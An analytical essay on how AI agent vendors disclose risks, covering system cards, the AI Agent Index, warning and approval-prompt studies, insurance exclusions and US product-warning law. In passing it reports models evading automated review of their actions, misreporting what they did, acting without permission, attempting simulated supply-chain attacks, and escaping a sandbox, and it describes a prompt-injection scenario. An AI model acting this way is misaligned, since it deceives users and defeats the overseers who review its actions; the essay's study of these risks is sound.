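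Many failures that users meet involve no attacker, and system cards cover these less evenly. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it never tried to get around an automatic review of its actions, which Sol did in 5% of cases. This is valuable evidence about overstepping, the hazard that Zhang and colleagues found more often than hijacking. But these were an AI company's coding tasks, and it is hard to say what the results imply for an agent that clears out a dental practice's inbox.

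Readers also often can't tell what result would have stopped a release. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the biological-weapons tests in the Fable 5.2 card. The numbers rise with each model, Anthropic judges that they have not crossed its threshold, and he wants to know what number would have. Similarly, if a vendor publishes a 4% attack success rate for prompt injection but not the rate at which it would have delayed the product, customers can't tell whether any result would have led to a delay.

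### What most vendors publish

These criticisms all concern companies that publish something. The AI Agent Index, the survey of 30 prominent products, is the best evidence on those that don't. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept those that were autonomous enough, widely used or made by a major developer, open to the public, and usable without programming skills. For each of the 30, they filled in 45 fields covering everything from pricing and permissions to safety tests.

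Seven of the researchers did this work, each handling certain kinds of fields, so that the same person judged a given question for all 30 agents. A second person checked every entry. The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents themselves. They wrote "none found" where they could find no information and "none" only where they had confirmed that something did not exist. Before publishing, they gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter of the companies responded in some form, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

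Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries across the 30 products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. The gaps were widest for platforms businesses use to build their own agents (66% of entries empty), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. They could document outside testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

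The four products with agent-specific system cards were ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study in the same paper, the researchers credit only ChatGPT agent and the Gemini product with a dedicated card, so the count, though low either way, seems to depend on how strictly one defines "agent-specific". Even among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four come with any published safety tests of the agent's behaviour, according to the AI Agent Index website.

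The Index describes the market on 31 December 2025, and much has changed since. It also leaves out information about the underlying model. If a company builds its agent on Claude and points customers to Anthropic's tests of browsing and computer use, the Index would not count those tests. I think the researchers were right to exclude them, because Anthropic tested its model with its own tools and safeguards. A company that connects the model to a payment system, or asks Anthropic to turn off the injection filter, has built a system that Anthropic did not test. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers risk "false assurance" from documents that cover only the model.

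### The charge of safety-washing

Staufer and colleagues argue that this pattern suggests a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level statements about safety and ethics but are selective with the evidence needed to assess the risk. They don't accuse the companies of lying, but they observe that developers reported capability benchmarks for nine of the 30 agents, often with no safety results for the same products.

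For 15 of the 30 agents, the developer refers to a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Internal safety results are published for at most five agents, so at least ten have a framework but no published internal results. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, says that an outside firm tried to break into its agent platform, but does not publish the method or findings.

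A blank field doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, as the researchers say. But HubSpot's customers can't tell a good unpublished test from a bad one.

Vendors can also reply that those who publish most are the easiest to criticise. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, yet it is among the eight products for which Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or security concerns. Moonshot AI, whose agent had information in only one of the eight fields, is not on that list, but this does not show that its agent is safer. Similarly, the security company Socket based its headline, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, on OpenAI's own card. The card describes outside tests in which Astra created fake identities and tried, in simulation, to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. If OpenAI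 had withheld those results, neither Socket nor a claimant's lawyer could have quoted them from the card.

I find this reply persuasive about incentives, but it is a poor defence against the Index, which credits vendors that disclose and leaves a blank for those that don't. Socket's article also supports both sides of the argument, because it complained that OpenAI's launch announcement, which most customers would see first, advertised the 0% and left out the card's unflattering results.

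The risk of helping attackers is clearly a good reason to withhold the wording of an attack that still works, but a much weaker reason to withhold failure rates. An attacker might use the fact that an agent fails more often on a screen than in code to choose a target, but attackers can find that out by trying, and customers mostly can't. Staufer and colleagues faced a similar problem, since their list of poorly documented agents could serve as a list of targets. They published it because everything in it was already public. Anthropic broke down Opus 4.6's results by surface, number of attempts and safeguards, which suggests that a vendor can publish a great deal without giving anyone a working attack.

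### Proposals for a standard card

Staufer and colleagues list a dozen formats for documenting AI, including datasheets for training data, "nutrition facts", audit cards, and eval cards, which are meant to standardise how developers report test results. They know of no comparable format designed for agents other than their own 45-field form. Most companies have not filled in such a form voluntarily, so the researchers suggest that structured requirements may be needed.

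A useful standard for reporting prompt injection results could be short. It would require vendors to state the product version, the surface tested, which safeguards were on, who the attackers were and whether they could adapt, the number of attempts, and whether the percentage counts attempts or scenarios. The last item alone would clear up most of the confusion over the 0.41% figure. The standard should also keep the Index's distinction between "none" and "none found", because a vendor that ran no test should have to say so.

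If vendors also published these fields in machine-readable form, their business customers could keep up with changes. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card within a week, and Anthropic released versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable about ten weeks apart. A small company that builds dental software is unlikely to reread 200 pages each time, but it could set up a program to flag when a rate goes up or a safeguard disappears.

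A common form alone would not make the numbers comparable. GPT-Red is OpenAI's own attacker, and a company with a weaker one would report a lower rate on the same form. Shared tests such as Gray Swan's help, although developers can tune their models to any test that stays fixed for long. The model's vendor could complete only part of the form. The dental software company would have to add which tools it connected, whether it left the injection filter on, and who has to approve a payment.

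## Whether warnings inform users and change what they do

A receptionist is unlikely to open a 200-page system card. She will learn about her agent's risks from a support page, a consent dialog or an approval prompt, if she learns about them at all. A warning protects her only if it changes what she does, and it can fail at several points before that.

### The steps of a warning

*Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011), a chapter of a US Food and Drug Administration guide, describes how researchers break a warning's path into stages, from first exposure to final behaviour. Six steps are enough for an AI agent. The warning has to reach the person using the agent, who then has to notice it, read it, understand it, believe it and act on it.

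The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 receptionists whose employers use the same agent. Each percentage applies only to the receptionists who passed the previous step.

| Step | Share who pass (invented) | Receptionists left |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches her | 50% | 500 |
| She notices it | 40% | 200 |
| She reads it | 25% | 50 |
| She understands it | 60% | 30 |
| She believes it applies to her | 70% | 21 |
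| She acts on it | 50% | About 10 |

Only about 1% of the receptionists do anything differently, even though at most steps half or more of those who reach the step get past it. Doubling any of the percentages would double the final number, but only the low ones can double without exceeding 100%. If the vendor rewrote the warning so clearly that 90% of readers understood it, the total would rise from about 10 to about 16. If three-quarters of those who noticed the warning also read it, the total would be about 32.

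A warning can protect people who never read it. A receptionist might copy a careful colleague's settings, and an administrator who acts on a warning can protect a whole office. Many US courts presume that a user would have heeded an adequate warning, but this is a rule about proof, and the evidence on what people actually do is mixed.

### Warnings on other products

The evidence from other products is more favourable than the invented numbers. Andrews describes a meta-analysis (a study that statistically combines earlier ones) of 15 experiments, in which warnings increased safe behaviour overall, although compliance varied a lot and a few warnings backfired. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) is a larger meta-analysis, with 243 results from 66 articles. It measures effects as correlations, where 0 means a label made no difference and 1 means a perfect relationship.

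Labels that urge people to cut down or stop had a correlation of 0.32 with attention but only 0.18 with behaviour. Labels about using a product safely had a higher correlation with behaviour, at 0.39. If half of a group sees a label and half of the whole group behaves safely, a correlation of 0.18 means that about 59% of the people who saw the label behaved safely, compared with 41% of those who didn't. At 0.39, the figures would be roughly 70% and 30%.

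This is encouraging for vendors, since most of their advice concerns safe use, such as keeping backups or limiting which folders an agent can open. But a correlation doesn't show what share of people follow a warning, and a study that puts a label in front of its participants doesn't account for the users, possibly most of them, who never see a warning on a support page. Andrews also summarises a 2004 meta-analysis by Argo and Main, who found that people paid more attention to warnings that were vivid, on the product itself or on products they didn't know well. Vendors' warnings about agents may therefore get less attention when they appear on a support page, and less still once people use an agent every day and become familiar with it.

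The best evidence from software comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examines what people did after 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome, using data they had agreed to share from their ordinary browsing. Users usually turned back when warned that a site would install harmful software or try to trick them into giving up passwords (phishing). They continued past 7% of harmful-software warnings in Firefox and 23% in Chrome, and past 9% and 18% of phishing warnings, respectively.

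Users responded quite differently to SSL warnings, which browsers show when they can't verify a website's identity. Firefox users clicked through 33% of these and Chrome users 70%. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but a badly configured website can set off an SSL warning when nobody is attacking. False alarms alone can't explain the gap between the two browsers. Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, so Chrome users may have grown tired of it. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which left its users to decide about the less worrying ones. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

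Browser warnings looked less effective in earlier laboratory studies. In two of them, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through Firefox warnings, compared with 33% of users who saw a similar warning in the field. In one of these studies, over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The setting could also influence participants in experiments on AI agents, who rarely have anything of their own to lose.

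Contract terms inform far fewer users than browser warnings do. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part. Forcing people to look at the terms may not help much. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* reports that about 2,500 users spent a median of six seconds on an installer's licence screen. The software company PC Pitstop hid a cash prize in its licence, and four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*. Users probably read responsibility clauses in AI agents' terms about as rarely.

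### General warnings about AI

Many AI products carry a standing notice that the output may be wrong. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) briefly reviews earlier research on such notices. Some studies found that disclaimers make people more cautious, and others found that experienced users often ignore them.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages from 3.12 to 3.40. Placement made no statistically significant difference. Some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

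The experiment is weak evidence for that last result. The 3.12 was the average for passages without a disclaimer, so the ratings can't be measuring a disclaimer's influence very well. Todkar also asked only for opinions, and nobody had to act on the advice.

In a stronger experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed what people did. They gave 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The programmers could hand in code only after it passed an automatic check, but the instructions explained at the start that the check covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was correct. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the check would miss.

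The programmers failed to fix the error in 43 of 71 such tasks, even though they had received a clear and accurate warning minutes earlier and had the skills to act on it. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The warning clearly wasn't enough, but we can't tell how much it helped without a comparison group that got no warning.

Seeing a failure seems to have helped more, though perhaps not for long. The programmers fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after the researchers had shown them how their solutions had done. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one in which the check had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small,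 but they suggest that one uneventful task may be enough for vigilance to fade, and users of an agent that usually works well will have many such tasks.

### Approval prompts as repeated warnings

An approval prompt is a repeated warning, each time about a particular action. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

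Users also turn off approval prompts more often as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that newer users let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

A high approval rate doesn't show that users approve prompts without looking. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of prompts, more than the 97% that real users approve. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would match the real users' rate but approve nearly all the dangerous ones.

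The growth in auto-approval is ambiguous too. Anthropic noted that because the default settings required approval for every action, some users may simply have been adjusting the product to their preferences. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so some of them may have switched from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn against reading repeated approvals as a stable preference. How closely people looked depended on time pressure and the importance of the task, as well as on trust. If a user clicks "don't ask again" because they are tired, the setting still applies the next morning.

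To test whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in human review doing badly, because it used this result to justify "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode caught 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they may have cared less than a developer whose own files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was not subtle. The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, which was the same throughout.

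In two other experiments, people caught far more. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The table shows the results for the most ordinary kind of prompt in each experiment.

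| Experiment | People | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description of the action | 20 | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval for every action | 34 | 39% | 60% |
| Anthropic, Claude Code prompts | 1,053 | One per session | 14% |

The experiments differed in many ways, and Yan's "bad" requests included harmless ones like calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants approved. Even so, people were best at catching bad requests where such requests were common. Bad requests are rare in real work, so Anthropic's experiment is probably the closest to an ordinary day at the dental practice, and the other two may overstate how well people catch them.

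Yan also tested whether letting people set rules in advance would help. One group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as they came up. They saw fewer prompts than the people who approved everything by hand (about 11 instead of 18), but 60% of the overreaching actions went through, compared with 40%. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already been careful. Some later recruits could join only this group, which makes the comparison less reliable. Participants in every group said they felt in control, so a vendor can't rely on users to notice when their supervision isn't working.

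### What makes a warning useful

Browser malware warnings worked because they appeared just before the danger, concerned one particular site, and were easy to follow, since the user only had to leave. They were also nearly always right. Few warnings about AI agents have all these qualities.

Users can only act on a danger they can recognise. Andrews reports that people understand specific disclosures better than general advice, and short ones better than long ones. Many approval prompts are short but not specific. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents harming people's files, counts 31 in which the prompt didn't tell users what they needed to know. For example, a request to run a setup script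 looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Another 80 reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information would help. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file and ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks normal, so a short permission prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

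With a short description of the action, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced it to 33%. A fourth screen gave the same facts as the log but plainly stated their combined effect, and participants approved 24%. The drop from 33% to 24% may be due to chance, since the researchers' range of plausible effects included zero. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%.

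Decisions also took longer with the better screen, with a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the short prompt. Someone who handled 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and would probably start skimming long before the end. A vendor that wants people to read detailed prompts therefore has to show fewer of them.

Confining an agent can reduce how often it asks for permission. Anthropic reported that prompts fell by 84% when Claude Code worked inside a sandbox and approved its own actions there. The remaining prompts should be the important ones. The share of prompts that users should refuse probably matters more than the total number, because if nearly all of them were still harmless, users would keep learning that "yes" is the right answer.

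Timing matters for similar reasons. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed research on labels shown alongside false posts and concluded that they reduce how much people believe and share those posts. The equivalent would be for an agent to warn the user, just before forwarding patient records, that the request came from a stranger's email. A general notice about prompt injection that the receptionist accepted in March won't help her recognise that email in June.

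Finally, the person needs to be able to do what the warning advises and to believe that it will work. Andrews notes that designers often neglect this. Of the vendors' usual advice, "keep backups" meets these conditions far more easily than "watch for unexpected behaviour".

### The case against relying on disclosure

The best-known attack on disclosure is *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They argue that laws requiring companies to inform people, such as those governing mortgage forms and medical consent, mostly fail, and that better drafting won't fix them. For such a law to work, legislators have to choose the right information, companies have to explain it well, and people have to read it and use it to make a better decision.

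Ben-Shahar and Schneider emphasize the quantity of disclosure. A single disclosure can be too long to absorb. Even short ones accumulate, because each company or regulator thinks only about its own, and someone who tried to read them all would have time for little else. Many people also don't want to make all these decisions. Disclosure stays popular because it costs governments little and seems to respect people's choices, and it can take the place of rules that would protect them better. *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) found no evidence that compulsory disclaimers in advertisements benefit consumers.

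The argument about quantity applies to warnings about AI agents, but the argument about legislators doesn't apply directly because most of these warnings are voluntary. The receptionist has to deal with a support page, a consent dialog, the terms of service and repeated prompts for just one of the several programs she uses in a morning.

The browser data are evidence against dismissing all warnings, because they show that some warnings change what most people do. Information also lets people choose precautions that fit their own risks. *Efficient warnings*, which argues that governments should provide information about risks, points out that one rule for everyone makes little sense when people have to avoid part of the risk themselves. For example, a dental practice with patient records should limit its agent far more than a hobbyist sorting recipes.

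The most important reply is that not everyone has to read the terms. Economists and lawyers have long argued that a minority of careful buyers can protect the rest, because a seller usually offers everyone the same terms and will lose the careful buyers if those terms are bad. Bakos and colleagues tested this argument, and their results are strong evidence against it. If two shoppers in a thousand open the licence and both walk away, the seller loses 0.2% of its sales. It would accept that loss if the terms saved it more than 0.2% of its revenue.

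A warning can have an effect through journalists and administrators even if few users open it. One reporter who reads it can bring it to thousands of people, as happened with Microsoft's warning about Windows agents. News coverage may also make the original warning more effective. In the 2017 meta-analysis, labels worked better when a wider campaign had prepared people for them, with a correlation of 0.49. An administrator who reads the warning can switch a feature off for a whole company, including employees who would never have opened the page. Someone who works alone, such as a dentist with a solo practice, has to do this herself. The 0.2% figure therefore understates what a published warning can do, at least in workplaces that have an administrator with the time to read it.

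None of these readers can help with an approval prompt, though. A support page stays online for months, and anyone can find the important sentence and pass it on. A prompt asking whether to send a particular file appears on one screen, usually for a few seconds, and if the receptionist clicks "allow" without reading it, nobody else can object.

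## Whether disclosures deter deployment

Warnings are more likely to deter an employer deciding whether to deploy an agent than a receptionist responding to an approval prompt. The receptionist is only deciding whether the agent may send one file, while her employer has time to read the vendor's documents, perhaps with a specialist's help. Insurers might also refuse to cover losses from agents, and a vendor might drop a product rather than publish its test results.

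Taking away an agent's payment card also counts as limiting its deployment, but a disclosure caused that decision only if the practice would otherwise have left the card connected.

### What security teams do with a warning

A company with a security team usually reviews software before its staff may use it. The team sends the vendor a questionnaire, asks for audit reports and test results, works out what data the product would access, and then approves it, refuses it or sets conditions.

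A specific disclosure helps a team set conditions on how it uses an agent. For example, a team that knows Cowork's network permissions don't cover web search can turn web search off. A vendor's general admission that prompt injection can happen is less useful, because the threat applies to every agent that reads text from strangers and so gives a buyer little reason to prefer another one.

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, gave the bluntest advice against deployment. In late 2025 it published a report on AI browsers, which can summarise pages and carry out tasks on websites. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, the report told heads of security that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports slightly milder advice, to block them until companies can manage the risks.

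Gartner's reasons overlap only partly with what vendors disclose. It cited prompt injection, which OpenAI's security chief had already called an unsolved problem, and mistaken actions, such as expensive but incorrect purchases. But it also complained that the browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security, which vendors are unlikely to say about their own products, and worried that employees would have the browser complete their compulsory security training. Gartner may have drawn on vendors' admissions for part of its case, but it could have made most of that case without them.

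The advice changed a little as it spread. On 16 December 2025 the University of Hong Kong's data protection office posted a notice, HKU's *Gartner* (2025), whose headline says that organisations should block all AI browsers. But the text says that Gartner advises thorough risk assessments and strict policies. One administrator could read the notice as recommending a ban and another as recommending a review, while a dentist who works alone probably wouldn't see it.

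None of this establishes how many companies blocked agents, or why. Even a survey of buyers would have trouble identifying the reasons. A manager who cites "security" as the reason for restricting agents may have read a support page, a Gartner summary or a news story about a deleted database, and would give the same answer in each case. Researchers would learn more by asking what the company had originally planned and which document led it to change that plan.

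### Microsoft and its critics

Microsoft's warning about Windows agents got an unusually large public reaction, so it is a good case for checking whether disclosures deter deployment. In November 2025, Windows Latest asked why Windows 11 should be the test bed for agents if Microsoft thought them risky enough to need separate accounts, isolated sessions and tamper-evident logs. Microsoft had presented these precautions as reassurance, but the article treated them as evidence of danger. It credited Microsoft for being open but said that people distrusted the company after Recall, a Windows feature that stored constant screenshots of the user's activity.

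The critics' articles can't be the reason the setting is off by default, because it was already off by default in the version of the page they were writing about. Microsoft may have learned to do this from Recall, which it delayed and made opt-in after a backlash. That backlash is a better example of public pressure changing a product, although people were objecting to what Recall did and not to a warning from Microsoft.

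The other is the per-agent consent for personal folders, which Microsoft documented on 5 December, 18 days after the revision that set off the coverage. The timing is consistent with critics having forced the change but doesn't prove it. The work had probably started before November, because companies rarely design, build and test a new operating-system permission in under three weeks. Microsoft also says on the page that it will keep adding "more granular security and privacy controls" during the preview, and lists granular permissions among its principles for agents. The criticism may still have hurried the work along.

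The page still described the setting as a preview in June 2026, eight months after Microsoft first published it. This could reflect caution, ordinary engineering delays or weak demand. Microsoft had not given up on agents, since by August it also had Copilot Cowork. At most, the reaction to its warning kept the company from moving faster on one feature.

### What insurers exclude

Insurers have more reason than most buyers to study vendors' warnings, because they pay for the losses if the warnings come true. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to businesses' general liability policies. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote these exclusions. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for some of its management and professional liability policies.

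These exclusions don't seem to be a response to particular disclosures, because they apply equally to an agent with a 200-page system card and an agent with no published tests. An underwriter who relied on vendors' disclosures would distinguish between the two, for example by charging less for an agent with good test results.

The published figures also leave out most of what an underwriter needs. To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen, how large they will be, and whether many customers will claim at once. An attack success rate by itself doesn't provide any of these estimates. Simultaneous claims are a particular problem because one copied attack could hijack all of a vendor's customers at once. OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved could have made underwriters more cautious, but they would have been more cautious anyway because they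 lack past claims to calculate from.

A general liability exclusion may matter less to the dental practice than it seems to. Standard policies don't count electronic data as tangible property, so they probably never covered a wiped inbox. A practice that leaks patient records would claim on its cyber policy, so a gap in that policy would be more serious. An exclusion can still deter a practice that has never opened a support page, as long as its insurance broker points it out. Public companies may also have to tell investors about losses they can't insure.

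### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had regressed in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even if that might be unsafe. In the dental practice, an agent might email every patient without asking and then report that it only drafted the messages. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had also become more persistent, which OpenAI had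 to balance against the unauthorized behaviour.

Publishing system cards could have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. The system card for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, and OpenAI advertised the model's 0% result for going beyond its authorized target. Readers of the next card would have looked for the same tests. OpenAI would presumably have had to publish worse results or drop those sections, and it avoided both by shelving the model.

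No law clearly required OpenAI to publish those results, since California's rules for large developers focus on catastrophic risks. When it introduced its governance framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said some of its internal practices go beyond legal requirements. So if publication did put pressure on the company, that pressure came mainly from its own earlier openness.

There are good reasons to doubt that publication decided the matter, though. OpenAI has released models despite alarming results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused some internal work. In September it released the model, initially to a limited set of organisations, and acknowledged that Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI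 also has internal checks that don't depend on publication. Its safety overview for Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", a test that can stop a model before even the company's own staff use it.

Jain also described the failings of GPT-6.1 Astra to reporters herself, which suggests that OpenAI was not trying to hide them. Still, a company gets much better coverage for announcing that it has held back a flawed model than for selling one. California requires a transparency report only when a model is released, so OpenAI did not have to write one for the shelved model, and the public got a description of the problems instead of full test results.

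Accidents are a stronger rival explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model had been involved in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) adds public warnings from former researchers, resignations, and a shortage of computing power that led OpenAI to stop taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. With so many other possible causes, nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of having to publish a card.

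The August delay is somewhat better evidence that a published document can restrain a vendor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines "critical" cybersecurity capability, was public before the company tested GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can hold a company to a threshold published in advance, whereas a system card published at launch comes out after the decision to deploy. But the framework is also an internal rule, and OpenAI might have followed it just as closely if it had been secret.

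As a result, customers had a fairly short wait. On 17 November, OpenAI published a card for the next version, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a section on deception.

### Silence as bad news

A vendor with poor results can also release the product and publish nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why this shouldn't work. If buyers know that a seller could prove its product was good, they should take silence as a sign that it isn't.

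Suppose ten vendors sell similar agents with attack success rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. Each vendor knows its own rate, while buyers know only the range. Publishing is free, and vendors can stay silent but can't lie. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 5.5%, so every vendor with a lower rate gains by publishing. The average rate among the silent vendors then rises, and the process repeats.

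| Vendors still silent | Rate buyers assume | Who now gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 5.5% | 1% to 5% |
| 6% to 10% | 8% | 6% and 7% |
| 8% to 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 9% and 10% | 9.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | Nobody |

In what economists call unravelling, every vendor except the worst discloses its results, so buyers know that a silent vendor is the worst. If this happened with AI agents, a law requiring vendors to publish their results would be almost unnecessary.

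This process clearly hasn't worked for AI agents, since the developers of 25 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index had published no internal safety results, and they can't all be the worst. One likely reason is that publishing can itself hurt a vendor, for example through a bad headline. In the example, if publishing hurts a vendor as much as looking three percentage points worse would, the process stops after only three of the ten vendors have published.

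Some vendors may also publish nothing because they never ran the tests. Buyers who suspect this can't conclude that a silent vendor got bad results. This makes silence safer for vendors that did get bad results and gives other vendors a reason not to test, although an untested agent is also a risk for the practice that buys it.

The theory also assumes that buyers are suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people are, using a laboratory game. One player knew a secret number and earned more if the other player guessed high. The first player could reveal the number or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The second earned more for an accurate guess, and so should have treated silence as a sign of a low number.

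Players with secret numbers mostly revealed the good ones and withheld the bad ones. Many of those guessing weren't suspicious enough when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld numbers did so because they expected this lack of suspicion. On average, they predicted the guesses accurately, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld.

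A security team choosing software has more time and more at stake than someone playing a game in a laboratory, and it can ask the vendor directly. A refusal to answer is harder to overlook than a missing disclosure. But the dental practice gets much worse feedback than the players did. It will probably never learn its agent's true attack success rate and may not notice a successful attack. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, argues that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". The AI Agent Index does a little of this by listing a vendor's "none found" beside a competitor's results.

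If buyers don't penalise vendors for publishing no warning, a candid warning may push them towards a riskier product. Microsoft's page led to weeks of unfavourable articles, while a vendor that published no warning gave reporters nothing to quote. In the example where publishing is costly, the seven vendors that don't publish have an average rate of 7%. A practice that chooses one of them because a competitor's published 3% sounds alarming faces, on average, more than twice the risk from each attack that it would have faced with the competitor's product.

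## How product-warning law treats a warned-of danger

A vendor that publishes no warnings gives reporters no warnings to quote, but it takes a legal risk. In most US states, an injured person can sue a product's maker by arguing that a reasonable warning would have prevented the injury. A vendor that warned clearly has a good defense against that claim, but a much weaker one against the claim that it should have built a safer agent instead of describing the danger. Both claims may be of little use to someone who lost only money because of the agent.

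### Why makers have to warn

Judges in each state have built most US product law case by case. Lawyers usually start from a Restatement, a summary of the case law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts don't have to follow a Restatement, but they often do.

The duty to warn developed later than the duty to make products carefully. In 1916 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, ruled that a carmaker owed a duty of care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. Cardozo wrote nothing about warnings, according to a history by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Under section 388 of the first Restatement of Torts, published in 1934, a supplier who knows that a product is dangerous, and has no reason to think users will notice the danger, must take reasonable care to tell them. That reasoning fits AI agents well, because OpenAI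 knows far more than a receptionist does about how its browser can fail, and can tell her at little expense.

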